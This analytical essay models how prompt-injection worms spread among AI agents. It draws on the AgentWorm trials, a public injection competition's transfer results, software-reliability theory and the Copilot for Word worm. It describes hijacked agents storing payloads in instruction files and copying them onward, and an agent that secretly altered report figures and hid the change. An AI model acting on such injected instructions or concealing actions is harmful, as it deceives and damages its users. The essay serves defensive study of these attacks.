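AgentWorm also has data on whether repeated attempts against one agent are independent. Zhang and colleagues compared the success rate on the first attempt with the rate after up to three attempts. GLM-5's first-attempt rate was 0.48, so three independent attempts would give a rate of 1 − (1 − 0.48)³ = 0.86, but the observed rate was only 0.56. For Minimax-M2.5, the expected rate under independence was 0.95 and the observed rate was 0.84.

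This simple comparison is slightly unfair, because the worm tried again only when the target had failed to store the payload, not when it had stored the payload but refused to execute it. For Minimax-M2.5, the payload reached the instruction file in 96% of trials and 84% succeeded completely, so a stored payload led to full success with probability 0.84/0.96 = 0.875. The first-attempt success rate of 0.62 then implies that one attempt stored the payload with probability 0.62/0.875, or about 0.71. Three independent attempts would store it with probability 1 − 0.29³, or about 0.975, so the corrected prediction for full success is 0.975 × 0.875, or about 0.85.

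| Model | First attempt | Three independent attempts | The same, corrected for the retry rule | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax-M2.5 | 0.62 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.54 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| GLM-5 | 0.48 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.56 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 0.46 | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.56 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.40 |

After the correction, attempts against Minimax-M2.5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi-K2.5 look almost independent. Against GLM-5 and Nemotron-3-Super, retries achieved much less than independence predicts.

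Part of that gap may come from pooling trials run under different conditions. If a payload always worked through the marketplace and never by any other route, the first attempts in a mixed set of trials would have a middling success rate and the retries would add nothing, even though no attempt influenced the next. GLM-5 comes fairly close to this pattern, with 90% success through the marketplace and 39% by each of the other routes.

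Pooling over routes and payload types is probably not the whole explanation. If attempts within each of GLM-5's nine combinations of route and payload type were independent, the final success rates would imply an average first-attempt rate of roughly 0.3, but the observed rate was 0.48. So even within a combination, an agent that refused once seems to have been likely to refuse again. Separate first-attempt rates for the nine combinations would settle this.

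The success rate would rise with more attempts even if a model's defences stayed the same, just as you are more likely to roll a six in three throws of a die than in one. The improvement with retries therefore doesn't by itself support Zhang and colleagues' interpretation that persistent conversation wears those defences down. If it did wear them down, the observed rates should be above the corrected prediction, but all five are below it.

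For spread among fixed contacts, T should differ between the two groups of models. A Minimax agent that resists a payload today may well accept it tomorrow, so over a long infection T is close to the share of agents that can ever be infected. A GLM-5 agent that resists will probably keep resisting, so T stays much closer to the measured 56%. An outbreak among GLM-5 agents could therefore leave many of them uninfected until a different payload arrives that they accept.

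### Cleaning and central updates

The assumption that a cleaned agent is immediately susceptible again is more realistic, since cleaning doesn't change the model or its settings. An operator who also switched on the sandbox would move the agent into the removed group of an SIR model, at least for this worm.

Reservoirs may make cleaning even less effective than projected. In one run of *Share-Borne AI Virus*, a single file infected 14 agents directly over 41 time steps and led to 22 of the run's 30 infections. AgentWorm's web page and marketplace skill could also act as reservoirs.

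A reservoir in one place is also easier to remove. If the marketplace withdrew the skill, new infections by that route would stop everywhere, but the payload would remain in instruction files it had already reached. The projection leaves out such interventions and holds the success rate constant until the outbreak reaches equilibrium.

How much that matters depends on timing. Starting from one infected agent at the Minimax-M2.5 rate, the projection's equations give about 2,700 infected agents after five cycles and 35,000 after eight. (Zhang and colleagues say in one place that near-total infection would take about five cycles and in another that it would take seven or eight. The equations support the longer estimate.) A central update that stopped transmission after five cycles would limit the outbreak to 7% of the population, but by the eighth cycle 87% would already be infected. A defender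 could learn little about the value of acting sooner from the 97% equilibrium.

### A worm that crosses frameworks

Zhang and colleagues also tried the attack on Hermes Agent, a separately developed framework. Their original worm failed, partly because Hermes loads the full text of a skill only when the agent asks for it. A version adapted to Hermes succeeded in 57% of 60 trials with Minimax-M2.5, compared with 91% by the marketplace route on OpenClaw.

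The worm that Zha and Wang reported in May 2026 spread between frameworks without such adaptation. Their program searched the source code of three frameworks for stored files that could carry the payload because their contents later reach the model, and it found 31. A scheduled task loaded the infected file, and the agent then sent the payload to a shared channel, so the speed of spread depended mainly on how often the task ran. The worm completed three-hop chains both within each framework and across frameworks.

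This shows that differences in software don't necessarily stop a worm, but it gives little basis for estimating R. Every attempt on GPT-4o-mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash succeeded, over one hop and over several, but Zha and Wang don't report the number of trials. They describe other results only in words, such as "high" and "lower" compliance for files loaded into different parts of the model's context. Whether one payload works on many models is a separate question from whether it can cross between frameworks.

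In one test, Zha and Wang prevented agents from writing files, and the worm could no longer persist but could still propagate. OpenClaw's sandbox stopped AgentWorm completely because AgentWorm has to be in the instruction file, but a payload that spreads within a single session could get past that defence.

Zha and Wang's defence, RTW-A, tracks where text came from instead of trying to recognise a payload. It labels outside content, and anything an agent writes after reading such content, as untrusted. An agent that can still send messages or change settings cannot load an untrusted file into its model. If the agent has to read outside content, such as an email or a web page, the software afterwards blocks those actions or requires approval for them. Core instruction files cannot change during normal operation, and new memories must fit a fixed format before the agent loads them automatically.

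Zha and Wang prove that, under these rules, attacker-controlled text cannot be stored, read again and then used to drive a dangerous action. The proof assumes that the software catches every relevant read and action, that labels are never lost, and that the model cannot remove them. It does not assume that the model resists the payload, so the rules would protect agents that all run the same vulnerable model from new payloads as well as old ones, a considerable advantage when susceptibility is correlated.

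The defence also restricts ordinary work. An email assistant that needs approval to answer a stranger's message can do much less on its own, and an owner in a hurry may approve whatever it proposes. Zha and Wang report that the defence blocked every attack they had demonstrated without disrupting legitimate tasks, but they tested it on only one of the three frameworks and have not published the delays it causes.

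## The Knight–Leveson experiment: independently written programs that fail together

A worm would spread less easily if agents ran several different models and each payload worked on only one of them. This protection depends on whether systems built by different people fail on different inputs. Software engineers faced the same question decades ago, when they began building critical systems from several independently written versions of one program.

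In N-version programming, N teams write the same program separately from one specification. The system runs every version on each input and uses the answer that most of them give. If one version out of three has a bug, the other two outvote it. Three copies of one version would not help, because all three would have the same bug. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) dates the proposal to 1978 and reports that people are trying it again now that language models have made extra versions cheap.

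How much the vote helps depends on whether the versions fail independently. If they do, and each of three versions fails on one input in 1,000, two or more fail together on about three inputs in a million.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, directly tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 versions of a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They were not allowed to discuss the project with each other. Each version had to pass its own set of 200 random test cases, because a shared set could have filtered the same bugs out of every version. Knight and Leveson then ran the versions on a million new inputs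 and checked the results against another program that had already gone through several million tests.

The versions were very reliable. Six never failed, and the average version failed on 702 of the million inputs. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the 127 or so expected from their individual failure rates if they failed independently. Three or more failed together on 704 inputs, compared with an expected count of less than one, and eight versions failed together on two inputs.

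Based on these counts, a majority vote among three randomly chosen versions would fail on about 37 inputs in a million, 19 times less often than a single version. If the versions failed independently, the vote would fail more than 600 times less often than a single version.

All the shared faults in the researchers' preliminary analysis affected versions from both universities, which suggests that they didn't come from bad habits learned at one university. One fault involved checking whether three points lie on a straight line. A program can do this by measuring the angle at one of the points, which is 0° if the other two are on the same side of it and 180° if they are on opposite sides. More than one programmer forgot one of these cases. The mistake caused 231 failures in one version and 37 in another, and the first version failed every time the second did.

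### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading proponent of N-version programming, and several of his former students rejected the result. They argued that the experiment's student programmers had followed no disciplined development process, had tested too little, and had worked on a problem too small to allow much diversity. They also said their own experiments had found few identical faults.

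In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their versions failed less often than those in any UCLA experiment with published failure rates. The UCLA study their critics cited most did not test independence, because it counted identical faults, and programs with different faults can also fail on the same input. Its 64-page specification also prescribed many of the algorithms, which left the programmers less room to differ.

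The reply gives only one side of the argument, but it cites a separate NASA-led experiment in which one of the critics took part. Twenty versions written at four universities again failed together more often than they would have if their failures were independent. A single version failed on 0.6% of inputs on average and a vote among three versions failed on 0.02%, so voting helped considerably there too. Nobody had yet run a controlled comparison of development processes, so a stricter process might have reduced the number of shared failures.

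*Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001), a later review, concluded that diversity improves reliability but found no agreement on how much. Airbus used different software versions in its A320, A330 and A340 families, but Boeing decided against this for the 777 because keeping the teams apart would have restricted the conversations between software and system engineers that catch mistakes in the requirements.

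### Why separate teams fail on the same inputs

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained how programmers who never communicate can produce programs that fail together. Imagine all the programs that people might write to a given specification, and let θ(x) be the share of them that fail on input x. If you pick two of these programs at random, both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaged over the inputs that the system receives,

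P(both fail) = E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var θ.

Independence would give only the first term, E[θ]², the square of the average failure rate. Since a variance cannot be negative, the programs fail together at least as often as independence predicts, and exactly as often only if every input is equally difficult.

For example, suppose that on 2% of inputs half of all programs fail, and that none fail on the rest. The average failure rate is 0.01, so if failures were independent, two programs would both fail with probability 0.0001. The actual probability is 0.02 × 0.5² = 0.005, which is fifty times higher.

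Differences in difficulty between inputs also limit how much voting can reduce failures. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's hypothetical examples, a version fails on an average of two inputs in 10,000. If versions failed independently, a majority vote among five would fail on fewer than one input in a billion. Under their model, it would take seventeen versions to reach that rate. If more than half of all programs fail on a particular input, adding versions makes the vote more likely to be wrong on that input.

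The formula also describes correlated susceptibility if x is a payload and θ(x) is the share of agents it can take over. The average success rate is then E[θ], and Var θ measures how strongly agents are susceptible to the same payloads. If all agents respond identically, θ is always 0 or 1, which gives the largest possible variance for a given average. If the average success rate is 5%, two randomly chosen agents are then both susceptible with probability 0.05, compared with 0.0025 if they are independent.

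Agents in a population don't vote, so healthy agents can't overrule an infected one. A worm can spread along a chain of agents if every agent in the chain is susceptible. For n randomly chosen agents, this has probability E[θⁿ], where θ is the fraction of agents susceptible to a given payload. If 2% of payloads each work on half the agents and the rest work on none, a random payload can pass through three agents with probability 0.02 × 0.5³ = 0.0025. If agents were susceptible independently of one another, the probability would be 0.01³ = 0.000001. Assuming independence therefore underestimates the probability by a factor of 50 for two agents and 2,500 for three, and the error keeps growing as the chain gets longer.

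### Using different methods on purpose

Separate teams may still use similar methods and so have trouble with the same inputs. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to teams that deliberately use different methods. If θ_A and θ_B are the failure probabilities for methods A and B on each input, then

P(both fail) = E[θ_A θ_B] = E[θ_A]E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

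If the inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other, the covariance is negative and the two versions fail together less often than independent ones would. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* notes that Eckhardt and Lee's result is the worst case even if the covariance is positive. A mixed pair cannot fail together more often than the worse of the two same-method pairs.

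Suppose each method fails half the time on its own 2% of inputs and never on the others. The probability of joint failure is 0.005, as before, if the two sets of hard inputs are the same, and zero if they do not overlap. The mixed pair fails together less often than independent programs would if less than 2% of the inputs that are hard for one method are also hard for the other. Two methods that look very different can still overlap more than this. For example, a programmer who forgets one of the angles in the straight-line test will make the same mistake in any programming language.

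Conversely, identical programs do not always fail together. Littlewood and colleagues describe Tandem computers that ran two copies of the same software and survived 82% of software failures because the copies were in different states. Different instructions and memories could likewise protect some agents that share a model, but the protection may be very uneven. The review also describes an experiment in which researchers reran Knight and Leveson's programs on slightly altered versions of inputs that had made them fail. The chance of failing again ranged from 0 to 99%, depending on the fault.

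### Shared errors among language models

Researchers use the term algorithmic monoculture for a situation in which many decision-makers rely on the same model, or on models similar enough to make the same mistakes. The simplest case is a group of copies. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, had ten copies of the small open model Llama 3.1 8B bet on which of two answers to a question was correct. The correlation between the errors of any two copies, ρ, averaged 0.70. The paper converts this into an effective number of independent forecasters,

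N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ),

which comes to about 1.4 for the ten copies. As N grows, N_eff approaches 1/ρ, so even a million copies would be worth only about 1.4 independent forecasters. In tests with 5 to 40 copies, the market's accuracy stayed roughly the same.

The correlation between models from four different families was lower, at 0.40, so ten models are equivalent to about 2.2 independent forecasters. Giving ten copies of one model different roles, such as sceptic or subject expert, reduced the correlation almost as much, from 0.60 to 0.44. Different instructions may therefore provide some of the diversity that different models do. However, most of the models were small, and the questions came from a test about common misconceptions, on which models trained on similar text are especially likely to agree.

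Begin and colleagues attribute much of the correlation to preference optimization, a training stage that teaches a model to favour the kinds of answers evaluators preferred. They compared versions of Tulu 3 from before and after this stage and found that ρ rose from 0.56 to 0.80 in the smaller model and from 0.47 to 0.75 in the larger. This stage also helps teach models to follow instructions, which gives some reason to expect that they share a susceptibility to injected instructions.

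*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) found an even higher correlation between larger models from different companies. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro estimated the probabilities of 568 events whose outcomes were already known, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Removing questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training made almost no difference. But part of the correlation comes from measuring error as the forecast minus the outcome. By that measure, two forecasters who always say 50% will have the same error on every question, even if they have nothing else in common.

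Multiple-choice questions avoid this problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 such questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, whereas random choice among the three wrong answers would give 33%. On a second set of questions, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Agreement was higher between models from the same company and between more accurate models, even when the companies and designs differed. If this pattern continues, replacing older models with better ones could make a mixed population less diverse.

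Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so random choice is a weak baseline. Kim and colleagues also counted only questions that both models got wrong, so the 60% does not measure how often two models fail on the same question, as Eckhardt and Lee's formula does.

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, addressed both problems. Their measure accounts for how often each pair of models is wrong together and how likely other models are to choose each question's wrong answers. The 38 models tested still shared more failures across ten sets of questions than chance would explain.

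To predict which pairs of models would share failures, they also compressed the models' answers to unrelated open-ended prompts, separately and in pairs. If two models write in similar patterns, compressing their answers together saves more space. Pairs with less in common by this measure shared fewer failures, with an average rank correlation of −0.22 after the researchers controlled for accuracy and similarity of meaning. The pairs that differed most had about half the excess shared failure of the most similar pairs. Differences in the meaning of the answers did not reliably predict fewer shared failures when the researchers controlled for accuracy alone. An operator who picks models because their answers differ in meaning may therefore gain little protection.

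### From wrong answers to injected instructions

None of these studies tested injected instructions. A model that answers a question wrongly usually lacks a fact or has learned a common mistake, whereas an agent that follows a payload may have interpreted the text correctly but treated it as coming from its user. Greater ability can even increase susceptibility, as it seems to have done for GPT-4o in Lee and Tiwari's experiments.

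Susceptibility also depends on the software around the model and on any training its provider has given it to resist injections. The share of factual errors that two models have in common may therefore not predict whether the same payload will work on both.

The AgentWorm trials give a little direct evidence. GLM-5 and Nemotron-3-Super come from different companies, but their infection rates were within three percentage points of each other on every route. If the two models' outcomes are independent within each route, the probability that both are infected on a randomly chosen route is 0.37, whereas multiplying their overall infection rates gives 0.31. The covariance in Littlewood and Miller's formula is therefore positive for this pair, but three routes are far too few to establish a general pattern. Better evidence requires testing the same injections on many models, as a large public competition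 did.

### When the attacker chooses the input

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that inputs arrive at random from a fixed distribution. That is reasonable for radar signals, but an attacker will look for the inputs that cause failures. In the example with 2% hard inputs, two versions fail together with probability 0.005 on random inputs, but the same two versions fail together with probability 0.25 if an attacker always picks a hard input.

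Testing has the same problem. Littlewood and colleagues calculate that about 4,600 tests without a failure give 99% confidence that a program fails on no more than one input in 1,000. This holds only if the tests resemble the inputs the program will receive in use. An attacker can ignore the inputs that a defender tested and look for the one in 1,000 that may still make the program fail.

Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, distinguish the chance that several models all err on a random input from the chance that they all err on one particular input. Their concern is fairness, since a low average error doesn't help a loan applicant whom every bank's model wrongly rejects. They prove that models trained on the same data can all fail on a rare type of case that the data leave out. Retraining with different random settings doesn't help then, because the data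 still lack that type of case.

A guarantee for each input is better than an average, but it protects less against an attacker than it appears to. If five models each err on any given input with probability 0.1, independently of one another, then all five err on it with probability 0.00001. Among a million inputs, about ten should still defeat all five models, and an attacker who can test the finished models needs to find only one of them.

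An attacker also doesn't have to rely on luck to find such an input. Gu and colleagues designed a picture to work against two models at once, and their mixed population would have been vulnerable to it even if a random picture had almost no chance of working on both.

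## A prompt-injection competition: how far attacks transfer between models

In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested whether injections that work on one model also work on others. The attacks came from a public competition in which 464 people tried to hijack agents running 13 models. Gray Swan AI, which tests the security of AI systems, ran the competition for three weeks and offered $40,000 in prizes.

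### 272,000 attempts

The competition had 41 scenarios. In each, an agent doing an ordinary task, such as sorting email or fixing code, read outside content that the participant could partly write. To succeed, an attack had to make the agent take a specified harmful action and, in most scenarios, hide this from the user in its final reply. A language model graded that reply.

Participants made about 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants succeeded against Gemini in all 37 scenarios of the main rounds, but against Opus in only 13. For every model, successes grew roughly in proportion to attempts, so there was no sign that participants were running out of ways to attack even the most resistant model.

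These rates don't measure transmissibility. Participants saw the agent's whole conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause, and the organisers asked providers to turn off their filters. Real attackers usually know less and face more defences. The payloads also didn't have to copy themselves, which a worm's payload must do.

### Trying each attack on every model

To test transfer, Dziemian and colleagues selected up to nine successful attacks for each combination of model and scenario, 2,679 in all. They ran each attack once against the 13 models and two others, leaving out the screen-based scenarios for models that can't read images. The attacks worked 53% of the time against Qwen3 VL, the most susceptible model, and 2.5% against Opus. Success rates also depended heavily on which model an attack had originally worked against.

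| Model originally beaten | Attacks | Success rate against other models |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44 | 44–81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 150 | 12–69% |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 and Grok 4 | 454 | 1–5% against Opus, over 10% against all others |
| Qwen3 VL | 276 | 0% against Opus, 1% against Sonnet, 25–64% against more vulnerable models |

Attacks usually transferred from strong models to weak ones, but rarely from weak to strong. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which helped with the analysis, points out the same asymmetry in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*. Dziemian (2026) concludes in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, a summary for Gray Swan, that an attacker who breaks the most robust model can probably break all the others.

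Against one of the other models, only 44% of the Opus attacks worked, so at most 44% of them can have worked on every model in the test. An attacker with several of these attacks would have a better chance of breaking every model than with a single attack, since each model would only have to fail against one of them.

Dziemian and colleagues suggest that an attack can overcome strong safety training only by exploiting a basic weakness in how models follow instructions, and that other models share this weakness. The scenarios may explain part of the pattern more simply, because participants beat Opus in relatively few of them, and those may be the ones in which any model is easy to mislead. In that case, Eckhardt and Lee's model of software failures would predict high transfer even for ordinary attacks. Comparing the Opus attacks only with other attacks from the same scenarios would help separate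 the two explanations.

The 44 attacks are also a small sample. A 44% success rate means about 19 successes, which is compatible with a true rate from about 30% to 60%. All 276 Qwen3 VL attacks against Opus failed, which is firmer evidence because it suggests a true rate of about 1% or less.

Dziemian and colleagues also caution that they ran each attack only once per model, and that many attacks failed on a second try against the model they had first worked on. For the Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. Transfer rates of 44–81% should therefore be compared with the success rate of repeat attempts, which is well below 100%. Participants could also see what worked on one model and adapt it for another, which would make transfer look more common than it is. The 50 most active participants produced about 88% of the activity, so the attacks reflect the habits of a fairly small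 group.

### Similar attacks and shared victims

The researchers also looked for successful attacks with nearly identical wording. The largest family had 63 attacks and covered 21 scenarios and nine models. All came from one participant, who used a template that presented the agent's situation as a simulation. One attacker therefore succeeded across these scenarios and models by making small changes to the same text, but this doesn't show that any single version would work on all nine models. Such a version would be more useful to a worm that cannot detect which model its next host runs.

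A more direct test of correlated susceptibility is to count the attacks that work on both of two models. *CounterSteer* (2026), a study of a defence against prompt injection, includes such a count for two unrelated open models, gpt-oss and Qwen3-30B, using attacks prepared against other models. Most of the attacks failed, but 62 worked on both, compared with the 8 expected if the models' susceptibilities were independent. One general type of attack produced at least 90% of the successes on each model, so the overlap may come from a single shared weakness.

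Attacks commonly transferred between models before this competition. *Current State of AI Agent Security*, a talk about an earlier competition with more than 2 million attempts, reports transfer rates of 15% to 50%, depending on the model.

### Newer models

Gray Swan held five more rounds between January and August 2026, according to Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, used 1,130 attacks from the first of these rounds to test its newer models and some competitors' models. These attacks had transferred well between models. The probability that an attacker succeeded at least once in 15 attempts was 2.0% against Claude Opus 5, 5.5% against Opus 4.8, 16.5% against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

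Anthropic was testing its own product, but it left out the safeguards that Claude users normally get, while competitors' public services may have included theirs. A more serious problem is that Gray Swan gives each developer the attacks on its own models to train defences. A model may therefore resist the competition's style of attack better than other attacks.

Results from Google DeepMind give some support to this concern. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) report that fewer than 1% of attacks transferred from the competition now succeed against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. The researchers then had a group of AI agents search for new attacks on each model separately, with up to 320 tries per scenario. The search succeeded in 34% of scenarios against Gemini 4 Argon and in 99% against each of three open-weight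 models, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The target actions only had to be unrelated to the user's task, not harmful, which probably made them easier to cause. Even so, resistance to old attacks is a poor predictor of resistance to new ones, and the gap between more and less resistant models remains large.

### The reproduction number in a mixed population

Suppose that agents on a random network run several models, and that an agent's model has nothing to do with its position in the network. Let s be the share of agents that run a given model and T the transmissibility to agents running it. An infected agent has κ further contacts on average, of which a share s run that model and become infected with probability T. Adding up over the models gives

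R = κ Σ sT.

The example network of 10,000 agents has κ = 35.4. If all agents run the same model and T = 0.1, R is 3.5 and an outbreak can grow. If the agents are split equally among four models and a payload works on only one of them, three quarters of contacts are with agents it can't infect. R falls to 35.4 × 0.1/4 = 0.89, so outbreaks die out. Diversity therefore protects even the agents that run the vulnerable model, which is a form of herd immunity.

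If payloads never transfer between models, splitting the agents equally among M models divides R by M. This is enough to stop an outbreak only if R would be below M if every agent ran the vulnerable model. Four models would not stop a payload with T = 0.5 on this network, because R would fall from 17.7 to 4.4, still above 1.

Transfer quickly weakens the protection. If a payload is only τ times as effective against the other models as against its original target, then

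R = κT[τ + (1 − τ)/M].

At τ = 0.5, using four models instead of one lowers R from 3.5 to 2.2. Each additional model lowers R by less, and R never falls below 1.77 because the payload still works half as well on the other models. At T = 0.1, getting R below 1 requires τ below about 4% with four models, or below about 20% with ten. If τ is above 28%, R stays above 1 however many models are used.

### What does a 50% transfer rate mean?

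The calculation with τ assumes that every payload is less effective on a second model by the same factor. But a transfer rate of 50% could also mean that half of all payloads work fully on the second model and the other half don't work at all.

Suppose four models are equally common and a payload always works on the one it was written for, with T = 0.1. It has an independent 50% chance of working equally well on each of the other three, and otherwise never works on that model. The table shows the size of an outbreak that takes off on the example network, calculated with Newman's equations.

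| Models on which the payload works | Share of payloads | R | Agents infected in a large outbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5% | 0.89 | no large outbreak |
| 2 | 37.5% | 1.8 | 3.5% |
| 3 | 37.5% | 2.7 | 9% |
| 4 | 12.5% | 3.5 | 17% |

The average R is 2.2, the same as with the discount, and 87.5% of payloads are above the threshold. Diversity still helps with most of these, because an outbreak that reaches 3.5% of agents does much less harm than one that reaches 17%.

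The competition data fit the all-or-nothing reading much better than a uniform discount, though neither fits perfectly. Opus resisted every attack taken from Qwen3 VL, while at least half of the attacks that had already beaten Opus worked on it again. Payloads evidently differ a great deal in which models they work on, which is the important feature of the all-or-nothing reading. But many attacks failed when the researchers repeated them on the same model in the same scenario, so success depends partly on chance and transfer cannot be strictly all-or-nothing.

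The coin tosses are also unrealistic because they are independent. An attack that worked on Opus was likely to work on any other model, and many of the same attacks worked on both models in *CounterSteer*. In the extreme case, half the payloads would work on all four models and the other half on only one. Then only 50% of payloads would be above the threshold instead of 87.5%, but each of those would spread as though the population had no diversity. The real pattern probably lies between these cases. Running every attack several times on every model would show where, by separating attacks that sometimes work from those that never do.

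Agents that exchange many messages give a payload many chances to succeed. If a payload succeeds on half of its attempts against one model and a quarter against another, the probability that at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds is 0.999 for the first model and 0.94 for the second, so the second model's advantage almost disappears. A mix of models is therefore most useful against payloads that some of them reliably resist.

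### Mixed rice fields

Zhu and colleagues (2000) reported that when farmers grew different varieties of rice together on a large scale, blast, a fungal disease, was much less severe. *Pathogen effectors and plant immunity determine specialization of the blast fungus* proposes that part of the benefit came from specialisation. A strain adapted to one type of rice did less well on the other, so a mixed field gave each strain fewer suitable plants. A strain's poorer performance on the other type corresponds to a low transfer rate between models.

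The benefit is harder to predict when resistance is partial. *The variety mixture strategy assessed in a G × G experiment* tested 18 strains of the fungus on each of three rice varieties, much as the competition's organisers ran attacks from each model against all the others. A strain that did well on all three varieties would correspond to an attack that had beaten Opus, and mixing varieties would do little to stop it.

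Resistance in rice also doesn't last, because new strains evolve that can overcome it. *Long-term blast control in high eating quality rice using multilines* (Ishikawa, Kuroda and colleagues, 2022) describes how Niigata Prefecture in Japan dealt with this. In 2005 farmers there planted 94,000 hectares with a mixture of blast-resistant lines of one popular variety, bred to keep its eating quality. The mixture was adjusted over time based on which strains were found in the fields. A similar policy for agents would combine models that do the same job but resist different payloads, and change the combination as new payloads appeared. The competition gives little reason to expect models to differ in this way, since those that resisted one set of attacks tended to resist the others too.

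### The weakest model as an entry point

A mixed population has the weaknesses of every model in it. Suppose each of four models is vulnerable to a given payload with probability 5%, independently of the others. If all agents run one model, 5% of payloads work, and those can infect every agent. If the agents are divided equally among the four models, 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%, of payloads work on at least one model, but usually on only a quarter of the agents. The average share of vulnerable agents is 5% in both cases. Diversity makes a break-in more likely but usually limits how far it can spread, so it is worse than using one model if a single hijacked agent can leak all the important files.

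Mixing models is a worse trade-off if the added models are weaker than the original. If an operator replaced half of a population of Opus 4.5 agents with Qwen3 VL agents, the average success rate of the competition's 2,679 attacks would rise from 2.5% to about 28%. A payload that never works on Opus cannot spread among Opus agents, but at T = 0.1 on the example network, it could spread among the Qwen3 VL agents once they made up 28% of the population.

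These percentages assume that the operator assigns models to agents at random. If all the hubs, which are 2% of the agents, ran the vulnerable model and no other agents did, R at T = 0.1 would be 3.3, almost as high as if every agent ran it. The outbreak could not spread beyond the hubs, but the hubs handle the most messages. An operator whose models differ in resistance to attack should therefore give the most resistant ones to the hubs.

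Combining only models of similar strength would avoid much of the drawback, but it isn't always clear which models those are. On the Gray Swan attacks that Anthropic used, GPT-5.6 Sol was the most robust of three versions of GPT-5.6, with a 20.0% chance of a successful attack within 15 attempts, compared with 30.4% for Terra and 43.9% for Luna. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's own tests with injections in outside content gave the opposite order. Attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time on Sol, 3.32% on Terra and 2.94% on Luna.

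## The Copilot for Word worm: one update for every user

A developer that learns of a successful attack can train its model to resist it, or add a filter, and protect every user at once, which no public health service can do. Microsoft's attempt to stop a worm in 2026 gives some idea of how much this advantage helps.

### A document that infects the next one

Copilot for Word is Microsoft's assistant for drafting and editing documents. It reads other files as source material, including files the user attaches and files it finds in the user's online storage. Håkon Måløy, a Norwegian data scientist, discovered that Copilot might follow instructions in such a file even if a human reader could not see them. He published the finding on his website in *Context Collapse, Part 3* (2026) but withheld the wording of his payload.

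TechRadar's *Expert warns this dangerous Microsoft Word worm can burrow into Copilot* describes his demonstration. While drafting a quarterly report, Copilot halved every financial figure and copied the payload into the new document without telling the user about either change. The report could then infect any document that Copilot drafted from it, even after the original file was gone.

As The Next Web's *A hidden line in a Word doc can rewrite your numbers* points out, the worm spreads only when somebody drafts or edits with Copilot while an infected file is among Copilot's sources. It therefore spreads only as fast as people do that work, and it spends most of its time in stored documents.

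This makes it more natural to count infected documents than infected agents. If an infected document serves as a source for m later Copilot drafts on average, and Copilot copies the payload with probability q each time, then R = mq. With q = 0.5, the worm can grow if m is above 2. Most reports probably never reach that, but a template that a whole department uses could far exceed it. Copilot's own file searches also raise m, because an infected file can become a source without anyone choosing it. Måløy's demonstration showed that q is above zero but didn't measure it.

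Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about prompt injection, said he had seen plenty of hidden text before but none designed to copy itself. Morris II had copied itself two years earlier in an application its researchers wrote, whereas Måløy's worm worked in a commercial product with more than 30 million paid seats.

### Two fixes in 144 days

Måløy reported the worm to Microsoft on 6 March 2026, with videos, steps to reproduce it and the exact payload. Microsoft confirmed the behaviour on 31 March. In early April it released a new version of Copilot's editing feature, and the original payload stopped working. According to iTnews' *Microsoft can't kill dogged researcher's Copilot for Word worm*, Måløy found a reworded payload that worked the same week, and Microsoft opened a second case the day after he reported it.

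Microsoft made its second fix on 14 July by upgrading the model behind Copilot for Word to OpenAI's GPT-5.5. By the next day, Måløy had made the attack work on GPT-5.6, the newest model available. He offered Microsoft two more weeks, then published on 28 July while the attack still worked. He had extended the initial 90-day period twice, to 144 days.

In July, Måløy's attack succeeded against a newer model than GPT-5.5, which Microsoft had just installed. The result shows that upgraded models can still be vulnerable, but not how well GPT-5.5 itself resisted.

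Microsoft said it had "addressed the findings reported by the researcher" and that it uses several layers of safeguards. Måløy wrote that the two fixes had not stopped this class of attack. Both statements can be true if Microsoft was referring only to the particular payloads he had sent.

Each fix also gained little time. If the April rewording kept working until the July upgrade, Måløy was without a working payload for at most about eight of the 144 days. He knew the product well and only had to satisfy himself that the payload worked. A criminal would also need it to keep working in many different documents and workplaces, but would not have told Microsoft about each new version.

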